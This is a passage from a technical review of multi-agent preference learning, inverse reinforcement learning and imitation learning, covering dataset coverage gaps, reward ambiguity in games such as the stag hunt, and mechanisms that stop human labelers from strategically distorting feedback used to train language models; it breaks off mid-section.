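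Overall prediction accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a reward model unless engineers break it down by type of comparison. A model fitted only to comparisons of (Stag, Stag) with (Hare, Hare) will predict new comparisons of that kind as accurately as possible, but its reward estimate for a lone defector will be arbitrary. Engineers can learn more by holding out comparisons that involve single-agent deviations and measuring accuracy on those separately. Where no such comparisons exist, they can fit several reward models from different random starting points. If the models give similar estimates for the recorded behaviour but different estimates for the deviations, the data are not enough to determine the rewards for those deviations. Similar estimates for the deviations are weaker evidence that the data are sufficient, because similar networks can make the same error.

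Trained agents give further evidence of gaps in the dataset. A predicted return that keeps rising while observed performance falls suggests that the agents have moved to behaviour the labelers never judged. A more direct check is to freeze all agents but one, train that one to maximise its predicted return, and show labelers the result beside the original joint behaviour. If they judge the new behaviour better for that agent, the original was not an equilibrium, and the dataset lacked the comparison that shows this. Repeating the check for each agent in every round takes a lot of training, but the number of runs grows with the number of agents rather than the number of joint policies. None of these checks protects against corrupted comparisons, which need separate remedies.

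Coverage is hardest to get when one agent is a person. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs in which the person who compares behaviour is also the AI system's teammate. In its example, the person steers a robot arm holding a peg, the AI system steers another arm holding a plate with a hole, and the person compares recordings of both arms. Those recordings must include the person's actions, but nobody wants to act out millions of training steps. When the real actions ran out, the AI system substituted random ones, so the person was comparing joint behaviour that would never occur.

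Bhambri and colleagues simulated the human partner and tested three established single-agent methods on driving and locomotion tasks. All three worked well when the partner followed one fixed policy and the AI system could observe the partner throughout training, which amounts to learning with a single agent. Performance was far worse when the system had no access to the partner's actions, and when it had access for only part of the training, performance dropped as soon as the access ended. The drop occurred even in a locomotion task where the system had already observed 100,000 steps of the partner's real behaviour, which suggests that it should have used those steps to build a model of the partner instead of falling back on random actions.

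A more flexible partner also made learning harder. When the simulated human chose among three acceptable policies at the start of each episode, performance fell even with full access. The AI system had to find a single policy that suited all three, and its comparisons were spread over three kinds of joint behaviour.

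## Inferring rewards from observed play

Researchers sometimes have plenty of recorded behaviour, such as years of traffic footage or auction bids, but nobody to compare examples of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* can infer a reward from these records. It assumes that the recorded agent was already acting well, and looks for a reward function under which its behaviour is optimal. Engineers can then train a new agent on that reward, including in situations that the records don't contain.

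Even with one agent, many rewards fit. A reward that pays the same for everything makes every policy optimal, so it explains any record at all. Algorithms therefore need a further rule for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. With several agents, acting well depends on what the others do, and researchers usually assume that the recorded agents were playing a Nash equilibrium. (Agents recorded while still learning break this assumption, and a later section returns to them.)

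### What one equilibrium reveals

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the whole set of rewards that fit instead of picking one. If $\pi^*$ is the observed joint policy, the *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which no agent gains by leaving $\pi^*$ alone:

$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s)\;\ge\;V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi^*_{-i}}(s)\qquad\text{for every agent } i,\text{ state } s\text{ and policy }\pi_i'.$$

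Suppose the record shows two hunters who always go for the stag together. If we assume they are rational, the first hunter does at least as well at (Stag, Stag) as at (Hare, Stag), and the second does at least as well at (Stag, Stag) as at (Stag, Hare). To learn this from comparisons instead, engineers would need a recording of a defection. But the game has eight payoffs, and the two inequalities involve only four of them, so the other four can be anything.

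Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of rewards that fit such a record. The table shows them beside the stag hunt rewards used so far, with the first hunter's choice and reward listed first.

| Outcome | True rewards | Inferred reward A | Inferred reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

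Under reward A, the stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium. Under reward B, (Hare, Stag) becomes an equilibrium, because the first hunter gets 2 whether or not it switches, and the second hunter's reward would fall from −1 to −10 if it switched. Agents trained on B may therefore settle on (Hare, Stag), even though in the true game the first hunter could gain 1 by switching and the second could gain 3.

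In a long game, the damage can accumulate. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which only the opening move matters. If the two players match, each receives a reward of 1 at every later step, and if they don't, both receive nothing from then on. (They call this a stag hunt, but the opening payoffs are those of the couple who prefer different venues.) An engineer who has seen only one of the matching equilibria can infer a reward under which mismatching is also an equilibrium. Agents trained on that reward may mismatch, and either could then gain about 1 per step by changing its opening move while the other doesn't. The gap is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 100 for a discount factor of 0.99, which is the largest order possible when rewards are bounded.

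Both failures depend on ties, which also cause trouble with a single agent, since a reward that scores two actions equally gives a learner no reason to choose the right one. Requiring the observed behaviour to be strictly better than every deviation would rule out both examples, but not the failure that is peculiar to games. Suppose reward A is the truth and the engineer infers the stag hunt's rewards, which are consistent with a record of joint hunts. Under the inferred rewards, each hunter strictly prefers not to deviate from the joint hunt. Yet (Hare, Hare) is also an equilibrium of the inferred game, and in the true game each hunter would gain 1 by deviating from it. This cannot happen with a single agent, because a policy that is strictly better than all others is the only optimal one.

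Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the reward to support every equilibrium of the true game, not just the observed one. That shrinks the set, but it requires observing or computing all the equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general. It also doesn't help in the last example, where the true game has a single equilibrium and the hunters were already playing it.

The inequalities are a better basis for implementation than the paper's explicit formula for the rewards that fit a non-randomising equilibrium, because the formula leaves out some rewards that fit. For a record of joint hunts in a one-shot game, it gives the first hunter the same reward at (Hare, Hare) as at (Stag, Stag), which excludes the true stag hunt.

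### What noisier play adds

A hunter who never takes a hare reveals very little about how good hares are. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to players in a quantal response equilibrium, who try every action some of the time and choose the better ones more often. For two players with policies $\mu$ and $\nu$, the logit formula rearranges into an equation for the first player's rewards:

$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,r_1(s,a,b)=\frac1\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\nu}(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

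Here $a$ and $b$ are the two players' actions, $\lambda$ is the sharpness of their choices, $V$ is the first player's value (including the bonus for randomness), and $P^\nu$ gives the probability of the next state when the second player follows $\nu$. Papers in this area usually write the *temperature*, $1/\lambda$, instead of $\lambda$. The left side is an average over the second player's actions, and the record can determine only that average.

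In the stag hunt, let $d_S$ be the first hunter's advantage from choosing Stag over Hare when the partner chooses Stag, and $d_H$ the same advantage when the partner chooses Hare. Their true values are 1 and −3. At $\lambda=5$ there is an equilibrium in which both hunters go for the stag 99.2% of the time. An engineer who observes those frequencies, and knows $\lambda$, learns that

$$0.992\,d_S+0.008\,d_H\approx0.97.$$

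The true values satisfy this, but so do $d_S=0.97$ and $d_H=1$, under which the stag is always the better choice and (Hare, Hare) is not an equilibrium. Noise in the hunters' play gives the engineer a precise number instead of only an inequality, but the engineer still cannot tell which game they are playing.

Observing the hunter with one more partner would distinguish the true rewards from the alternative. If that partner goes for the stag half the time, a hunter with the true rewards would choose Stag in 0.7% of hunts, and one with the alternative rewards in 99%. Comparisons would also distinguish them. If a labeler judges whether (Stag, Hare) or (Hare, Hare) is better for the first hunter, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that (Stag, Hare) wins 5% of the time under the true rewards and 73% under the alternative. Comparisons complement observed play here, and it makes sense to spend the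 labeling budget on outcomes that the players avoid.

Games with many steps add a second ambiguity, because the function $V$ in the equation is unknown and any choice of it produces a reward that explains the play. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the average reward becomes identifiable, up to a constant, if the same player is observed in two settings whose dynamics and discount factors differ enough to satisfy a rank condition. A new opponent can provide the second setting, since it changes what follows from each action. But the theorem requires the player's average rewards to be the same against both opponents. They differ in the stag hunt and in most other games where a player's reward depends on what the others do.

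To recover the full reward, and not just an average, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that it is *separable*:

$$r_1(s,a,b)=r_A(s,a)+r_B(s,b).$$

If rewards are separable, suitable data from two environments identify the reward up to a constant. Separability is a strong assumption because it makes the advantage of one action over another independent of the partner's choice, so $d_S$ would have to equal $d_H$. In a one-shot game, every player would then have an action that is best whatever the others do, leaving nothing to coordinate. With separable rewards, players have a strategic reason to consider each other's actions only where those actions affect the states they reach.

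The method also needs a lot of data. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the number of samples

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4}\right)$$

is enough to bring the gap in the noisy game below $\varepsilon$. The notation leaves out constants and logarithms, $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|B|$ count the states and each player's actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is a lower bound on how often the players use their rarest action. With more players, the product of their action counts grows exponentially.

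The last factor, $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, can be very large. At $\lambda=1$, the hunters go for the stag 6% of the time and the factor is about 80,000. In the equilibrium at $\lambda=5$ where they nearly always hunt the stag, it is about 270 million. The result is an upper bound, so the real requirement may be far lower, but it is plausible that the requirement grows as players get better, because better players reveal less often what they think of the alternatives. The result also assumes that engineers can sample any state and joint action on demand, which is possible with a simulator but not with an archive.

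### Rewards that fail with new partners

This ambiguity causes practical problems when the partners change. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) splits the multi-agent problem into one single-agent problem per player, holding the others at their observed behaviour. This guarantees that the observed equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards, without the need to solve a game.

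One test of the method used the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both swerve, they get 0. In the observed play, the first driver swerved and the second went straight. From this, the method inferred that the first driver's reward was about 0.26 for swerving and −0.25 for going straight, whatever the other driver did, and that the second driver's rewards were almost the reverse. These rewards explain the observed play perfectly, but a second driver who acted on them would go straight even against a driver who never swerves, and crash.

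Fu and colleagues then measured the effect in simulated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. They inferred one bidder's reward from auctions against three rivals, then lowered the rivals' average value for the item. A bidder who knew the true reward earned 0.464 on average in the new auctions. A bidder trained on a reward inferred by a neural network earned 0.366, no better than the 0.386 from repeating the old bidding strategy. When Fu and colleagues built the auction's rules into the reward and inferred only how much the bidder valued the item, the bidder earned 0.458. All three approaches had done reasonably well against the original rivals, so a test against those rivals alone would have missed most of the difference.

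The restricted reward worked because a bidder's valuation can be deduced from their bids in this kind of auction. Without such structure, Fu and colleagues suggest recording the same agent with many different partners, the remedy that worked for $d_S$ and $d_H$ above. They call the goal *player-agnostic rationality*, meaning that the inferred reward should remain valid against any opponents. Their formal definition is weaker than this idea because it compares only the best scores achievable under the inferred and true rewards. A reward that favours the wrong action can therefore satisfy the definition if its best score equals that of the true reward.

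### Is the noisy equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi had a second reason for studying noisy players. They state that the bonus for randomness leaves a game with exactly one equilibrium, which would remove the problem of several equilibria. They cite a 2021 paper by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove on learning in competitive games for this claim, and their own theorems set no minimum level of noise.

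The stag hunt is a counterexample, since it has one quantal response equilibrium at $\lambda=1$ but three at $\lambda=5$ (a temperature of 0.2). All of these equilibria are symmetric, because each hunter is more willing to go for the stag when the partner is. The number of equilibria changes at about $\lambda=3.6$, so the equilibrium is unique only if the hunters are fairly erratic.

The equation for average rewards holds at whichever equilibrium the players are in, but knowing the rewards isn't enough to predict which equilibrium new agents will reach. Suppose an engineer watches hunters who go for the stag 99% of the time at $\lambda=5$, recovers their rewards exactly, and trains new agents on them with the same randomness bonus. The new agents may almost never go for the stag. The theorem's guarantee would still hold, because it limits only what an agent can gain by deviating in the noisy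 game, and an agent gains nothing by deviating from either equilibrium.

### Zero-sum games and players of unknown precision

In two-player zero-sum games, the minimax problem has exactly one solution because the randomness bonus makes the objective strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. This uniqueness has made zero-sum games the most productive setting for recovering rewards from noisy play.

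In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe each payoff by $d$ known features and look for the weights $\theta$ in $Q(a,b)=\phi(a,b)\cdot\theta$. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, their choice frequencies yield $m+n-2$ linear equations, one for the log-odds of each action against a reference action. The weights are unique exactly when these equations have rank $d$. With ten actions each, there are 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so the weights can be unique only if 18 or fewer features describe the whole payoff table. When the rank condition fails, the method returns a set of candidate weights.

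Liao and colleagues assume that engineers know how noisy the players are. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) drop that assumption in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. But doubling both the payoffs and the temperature leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a careful player with little at stake is indistinguishable from a careless one with a lot at stake. Virk and colleagues therefore assume that the length of the vector $\theta$ is known. They use least squares to find the ratio of $\theta$ to the temperature, then use the known length to separate the two.

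They simulated games with ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations.

| Method | Temperature used | Error in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | estimated | 0.12 |
| Earlier method | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Earlier method | 1 | 0.50 |
| Earlier method | 4 | 1.04 |

The new method was given the true length of $\theta$, so doing as well as a method given the true temperature is less remarkable than it looks. Assuming the wrong length does less harm than assuming the wrong temperature, because the recovered payoffs keep the right proportions and only their overall size and the temperature are off.

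In a general-sum game, each player may have a different temperature, so each player's rewards may have their own unknown scale. If they do, we cannot justify adding the rewards together from observed play alone. The same problem arises with comparisons from labelers of unequal reliability.

### Copying behaviour instead

If the aim is only to reproduce what the experts did, *imitation learning* is more direct than inferring a reward because it copies their actions, and it can do just as well when the partners stay the same. Fu and colleagues tested both approaches on Keep-Away, a game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and another tries to push it away. The most that either agent could gain by deviating from its policy averaged 0.03 for copied policies and 0.07 for policies trained on inferred rewards, a difference within the variation between runs.

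Even when a policy copies the expert perfectly, agents may gain by deviating from it. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider a mediator, such as a route-planning app, that learns from expert recommendations and advises drivers who are free to ignore it. They measure the quality of the copy in two ways. The *value gap* is the most that any agent loses under the copy, compared with the expert, when everyone follows the advice. The *regret gap* is how much more an agent could gain by disobeying the copy than by disobeying the expert. Standard single-agent methods, applied to the joint policy, make the value gap small. Tang and colleagues proved that a small value gap guarantees almost nothing about the regret gap, which can grow in proportion to the length of the game even when every situation and action occurs exactly as often under the copy as under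 the expert.

Their proof uses a small constructed game, but a ten-day version of the hunters' game shows the same thing. A hunter who goes for the hare alone earns 5, which makes each day a prisoner's dilemma. The experts hunt the stag together until one of them defects, and from then on both take hares. A hunter facing this policy can gain at most 1, by defecting on the last day. Neither expert defects, so the record contains only joint stag hunts. A copy that goes for the stag every day, whatever happens, reproduces that record exactly, but a hunter who faces it can gain 1 on each of the ten days by defecting.

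A longer record of the same experts would not help, because they never defect and so never show how they would respond to a defection. This is another form of the coverage problem in the previous section, except that the data lack the reaction to a deviation rather than its payoff.

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that obtain the missing reaction. MALICE works from a fixed record and gives extra weight to the states that a deviating agent would reach. It requires the experts to visit every state at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time. If the weighted copying error is $\varepsilon$, the game lasts $H$ steps and a single wrong step can reduce the total reward by at most $u$, the regret gap is at most of order $\varepsilon uH$. The bound for ordinary copying is larger by a factor of $1/\beta$, which is a thousand if the rarest state makes up a thousandth of the record. BLADES works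 without this coverage by simulating each deviation and asking an available expert what they would recommend in the states that follow. Both algorithms loop over every deviation available to every agent, and Tang and colleagues left practical versions to later work.

Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, ask whether similarity between states can make up for missing coverage. Earlier bounds for learning from a fixed record depend on a *concentrability coefficient*, the largest ratio of how often a deviating agent would reach a state to how often that state appears in the expert data. This coefficient is infinite if even one reachable state is missing from the data. Viano and colleagues study *linear Markov games*, in which each player's rewards and transitions are linear functions of $d$ known features when the other players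 follow the expert policy. They replace the ratio with a coefficient $C_\varphi$ computed from the features. It is never larger than the original and can be finite where the original is infinite, because a state the experts never visited may resemble states they did.

Plain copying then reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium from roughly $H^5C_\varphi^2d/\varepsilon^2$ recorded games, ignoring logarithms and bounds on the size of the rewards and transitions. Doubling the game's length $H$ multiplies the number of recordings needed by 32 if nothing else changes.

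How much this helps depends on the features. If every state has the same features, $C_\varphi$ falls to 1, its lowest possible value, but such features cannot describe a game in which actions affect what happens next. In the ten-day hunt, the features must distinguish a day after a defection from an ordinary day, or the copy cannot represent the experts' policy. But if they do, a record of joint hunts may again contain nothing useful about the day after a defection.

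Being able to question the expert also removes this difficulty. Viano and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for that setting, and the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features, not on any concentrability coefficient. A version with neural networks clearly outperformed plain copying at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A program can play either game perfectly and answer any number of questions about positions that never arise in good play, but no one can expect the same of a human driver or negotiator.

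## Handling feedback from people and agents who gain by distorting it

The methods described so far assume that comparisons and recorded play are honest, which is risky when the people who supply them care how the trained system will behave. Someone who mildly dislikes long answers can pretend to hate them, and so pull the model further towards short ones than honest feedback would. Economists call a procedure *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report.

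Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt this definition to preference learning. Each of $k$ labelers has their own reward function and compares a fixed set of $n$ pairs. An honest labeler answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from that reward, and a strategic one answers as if they had a different reward. Training turns all the answers into a policy $\hat\pi$. The procedure is strategyproof if, for every labeler $i$,

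$$\mathbb E\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^{\text{honest}},D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^{\text{false}},D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every false reward and all possible answers $D_{-i}$ from the other labelers. Here $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected reward that policy $\pi$ gives labeler $i$, according to that labeler's true preferences. If a labeler can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by lying, the procedure is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof. The developer wants the policy with the highest welfare, meaning the average of the $J_i$.

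### How one labeler can reverse a policy

Suppose only one feature of behaviour matters, such as how cautious a model's answers are, and a policy can set it anywhere from −1 to 1. Each labeler's reward is the setting multiplied by that labeler's own weight. Training averages the weights and sets the feature to 1 if the average is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Five labelers have true weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.9. The average is 0.1, so the policy chooses 1, and the fifth labeler gets −0.9. If that labeler reports −2.9 instead, the average becomes −0.3 and the policy chooses −1. The fifth labeler then gets 0.9, but the total for all five falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

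The labeler conveys the false weight of −2.9 through comparisons. When two recordings differ by 1 in caution, an honest labeler with a weight of −0.9 picks the less cautious one 71% of the time. A labeler imitating a weight of −2.9 picks it 95% of the time, so the lie consists of almost never choosing the more cautious recording, even when the choice is close.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that published methods for combining diverse preferences have the same weakness. In one example, action A has the features (1/2, 1/2) and action B has (3/4, 0). One labeler cares only about the first feature and another only about the second. Their total reward is 1 from A and 3/4 from B, so a method that maximises total reward picks A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's apparent total drops to 1/2 and the method picks B, which raises the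 first labeler's actual reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The same lie works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler if the second labeler cares equally about both features.

The damage from a lie can be far larger than the liar's gain. In another example, a labeler pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. Training then favors an action that is worth a tiny amount to the liar and nothing to anyone else over one that is close to the best possible outcome for the group.

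Several labelers can exaggerate at once. *The Battling Influencers Game*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, studies people who each want an average of everyone's reports to land near their own target, where reports must stay within a fixed range. When all the targets differ, in every equilibrium without randomising, all participants except at most one report at the edge of the range.

If two people report on a scale from 0 to 6, and each wants the average to match their own target, those with targets on opposite sides of 3 will report 0 and 6, for an average of 3. The reports are the same whether the targets are 2 and 4 or 1 and 6, so they don't show how strongly either person feels. If the targets are 1 and 2, the reports are 0 and 4, and the second person gets the average they want by reporting a number above the midpoint when their target is below it. Capping the reports limits how far each person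 can move the average, but it doesn't make the reports honest.

### The price of a general guarantee

In general, a training method cannot remove the incentive to lie without giving up much welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. With 100 labelers, that is 1%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this limit.

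The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. Each candidate in an election becomes an action with its own feature. Each voter becomes a labeler with a reward of 1 for their favourite action, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost nothing for the others. The action that training selects wins the election. If no labeler can gain by lying about their preferences in training, then no voter can gain by doing so in the election.

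The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if at least three candidates can win and a voting rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule must be a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite. A strategyproof training method that doesn't randomise must therefore either follow a single labeler's preferences or choose between only two actions.

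Obeying a dictator and confining the method to two actions can both lose most of the available reward. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. Obeying the dictator then produces a total reward of about 1, when the second choice would have produced almost $k$. A method confined to two actions can produce almost nothing when all the labelers prefer a third.

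Randomising doesn't raise the limit, which is $1/k$ of the best total reward for $k$ labelers. Suppose each labeler has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and about 0 to the others, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. Drawing a labeler at random and choosing their favourite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost $k$. A random draw does reach the limit if rewards are never negative, because each labeler gets their favourite with probability $1/k$, so the expected total is at least $1/k$ of the best.

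The theorem allows any pattern of preferences over three or more actions. A method can do better if the decision splits into separate two-way choices.

### Taking the median

In the example with five labelers, the policy has only two sensible settings, and replacing the average with the median removes the incentive to lie. The median of the true weights is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if the fifth labeler reports −2.9 or any other number below 0.3.

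By the same reasoning, a labeler can't gain by misreporting their weight on any feature that a policy can set independently. If the median has the same sign as the labeler's weight, the policy already does what the labeler wants. If the labeler's weight is positive and the median is negative, the labeler's honest report is already above the median, so raising it changes nothing and lowering it could only push the median further down.

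Kleine Buening and colleagues build this into an algorithm they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, construct a region that contains the labeler's reported weights with high probability.
3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median of each feature's weights across the labelers.
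4. Choose the policy whose worst-case reward over all these medians is highest.

The algorithm assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that policies can set each feature's average independently of the others. The second assumption often fails. Suppose answers become longer whenever they become more detailed, so a policy must raise both features or lower both. Three labelers have weights for detail and length of (1, −0.5), (0.1, −0.5) and (0.1, 1). The median weights are 0.1 and −0.5, which sum to −0.4, so the policy gives short answers. The first labeler would gain more from detail than they would lose from length. If they falsely report a weight of 1 for length, the median for length rises to 1 and the policy gives long answers.

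When the assumptions hold and the algorithm knows every reported weight exactly, lying never pays. With a finite number of comparisons, estimation errors can change the sign of a median and leave some room for manipulation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ is large if the labeler's pairs reveal little about the features of some possible policy. Quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves the possible gain. A single learner needs data that cover only the best policy, but this bound requires every policy to be covered, because a lie could steer training towards any of them.

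The bound on lost welfare has two terms:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labelers' data cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of labelers. With 100 labelers and 10 features, bringing $k\sqrt{d/n}$ down to 0.1 takes 10 million comparisons from each labeler. This is an upper bound, and the algorithm may need far fewer in practice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments that would show how many.

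The first term, which is meant to cover the difference between the median and the average, does not always vanish as the number of labelers grows, though it is supposed to. If five labelers have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 and −0.9, the median is 0.1, so the policy chooses 1 and total welfare is −1.5. Choosing −1 would have made it +1.5. The median does not reflect how strongly people feel, so three labelers who hardly care outvote two who care a great deal.

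Expanding the group to 5,000 people in the same proportions doesn't help, because the median and average stay the same. The lemma behind the first term is stated for any distribution of weights without heavy tails, but this group is a counterexample. The guarantee requires a population whose median and average coincide, with enough people near the middle. A developer can check for the problem by comparing the median and average of the fitted weights, although exaggerated answers would distort the average.

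### When ordinary preference training rewards exaggeration

Most developers fit a single reward to everyone's comparisons instead of estimating each labeler's weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that whether labelers gain by exaggerating under this pooled training depends on how decisive they are.

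Suppose rewards are again weighted sums of known features, and the finished model faces the same mix of questions as the labelers did. Suppose also that it chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that each person then fares as well, on average, as if the finished model answered each question by copying the choice of a labeler drawn at random.

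An honest labeler with weak preferences sometimes picks the answer they like less, and the model sometimes copies that choice. Pretending to have stronger preferences makes both less frequent. If every labeler supplies a fixed share of the labels for each question, anyone who isn't indifferent gains by exaggerating more, however much they already exaggerate.

If honest labelers always pick the answer they prefer, however, a labeler cannot exaggerate the strength of a preference. A labeler can lie only by choosing the answer they like less, which can only hurt them, so pooled training is strategyproof. As labelers become more decisive, pooled training approaches this case exponentially fast, at a rate set by the pairs of answers they value most nearly equally.

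The first group of five compares two answers to one question, and the answers differ by 1 in caution. If all five labelers answer honestly but noisily, they choose the more cautious answer in 52.7% of comparisons. That share falls to 48.0% if the fifth labeler imitates a weight of −2.9, and to 46.9% if that labeler never picks the more cautious answer. But if all five are completely decisive from the start, the share is 80%, and the fifth labeler cannot reduce it.

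The theorem doesn't cover systems that always give the highest-scoring answer, as many do. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training often amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. Suppose two labelers rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. If each judges every pair once, B comes first with 7 wins to A's 6. If one of the first two falsely ranks B last, B wins only 5 and A comes first. The lie gets that labeler their preferred answer even though all three labelers are completely decisive.

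Developers can also use the random draw deliberately. This method, called *random dictatorship*, is strategyproof when each labeler's chance of selection is fixed in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce its effects, either exactly or as closely as desired. Taking a majority vote on each question separately is also strategyproof, because each vote affects only the choice between that question's two options.

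A random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people care. For the group with weights of 0.1 and −0.9, it chooses 1 with probability 60%, and total welfare averages −0.3. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the best policy has no limit in the worst case, which arises when a few people care strongly and a large majority leans weakly the other way.

Four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, showed no such extreme pattern, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in them. The calculation assumes the recorded choices are honest, so it measures how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose, not how often people lie.

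### Paying for honest answers

Payments can make it expensive to exaggerate preferences while preserving information about how strong those preferences are. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows why a developer who maximises total welfare might want to use payments. Without them, groups can usually gain by misreporting. The clear exception is a group that values all answers equally, which has no reason to lie.

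The classic remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the policy with the highest reported total and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the first group of five, the fifth labeler gains 1.8 by lying to reverse the policy, but the other four go from a total of 1.4 to −1.4. The fifth labeler must therefore pay 2.8, for a net loss of 1.0. If they report honestly, the policy stays the same and they pay nothing.

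The table shows total welfare for both groups, excluding payments. In the second group, the labeler who profits by lying has a weight of 0.1 and reports 2.

| Rule | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, −0.9: honest | After a profitable lie | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.9, −0.9: honest | After a profitable lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | none exists | −1.5 | none exists |
| Random labeler | 0.3 | none exists | −0.3 | none exists |
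| Average with VCG charges | 0.5 | none exists | 1.5 | none exists |

VCG does best here, but it requires a conversion between reward and money, which comparisons of behaviour don't provide. It also charges people who normally expect to be paid, although a fixed fee that doesn't depend on their answers could offset this. VCG is vulnerable to collusion too. If two labelers in the first group both report −10, neither report alone determines the outcome, so neither labeler pays. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their median algorithm to work without payments, which they describe as often impractical in real applications.

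Peer prediction pays labelers according to how their answers relate to those of other labelers, so it works when nobody can check which answer is right. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) extends the idea to pairwise comparisons. Honest answers form an equilibrium under such payments. This is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is a labeler's best choice only if the others are honest too.

Peer-prediction games can have other equilibria that pay more than truthful reporting. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers playing a simple version soon coordinated on false reports that earned them more than the truth. People with no financial reason to be honest reported more truthfully than these workers did.

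*Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that peer prediction models assume people care only about the payment, not about how anyone uses their reports. That may describe a bored contractor who clicks at random, but a labeler who wants to change the model will lie whenever the change is worth more to them than the lost pay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labelers separately, and a developer needs to know which kind they have before choosing a scheme.

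When the same people give feedback repeatedly, a developer can give more influence to those who report honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that identifies the most accurate labeler over time and adjusts everyone's weights accordingly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies several strategic workers at once, and mentions navigation apps that learn from drivers' reports. A driver's report of a jam can be checked against later traffic, but there is no comparable check on whether a labeler truly preferred one answer on a controversial topic.

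### Strategic demonstrations to a shared assistant

People can mislead a system with their actions as well as their answers. In an *assistance game*, a robot acts on behalf of a person and must infer that person's reward from what they do. Both want the same outcome, so the person has good reason to teach the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Each would like the robot to learn a version of the group's interests that favours their own.

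An earlier paper with the same title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), describes what each person is trying to maximise:

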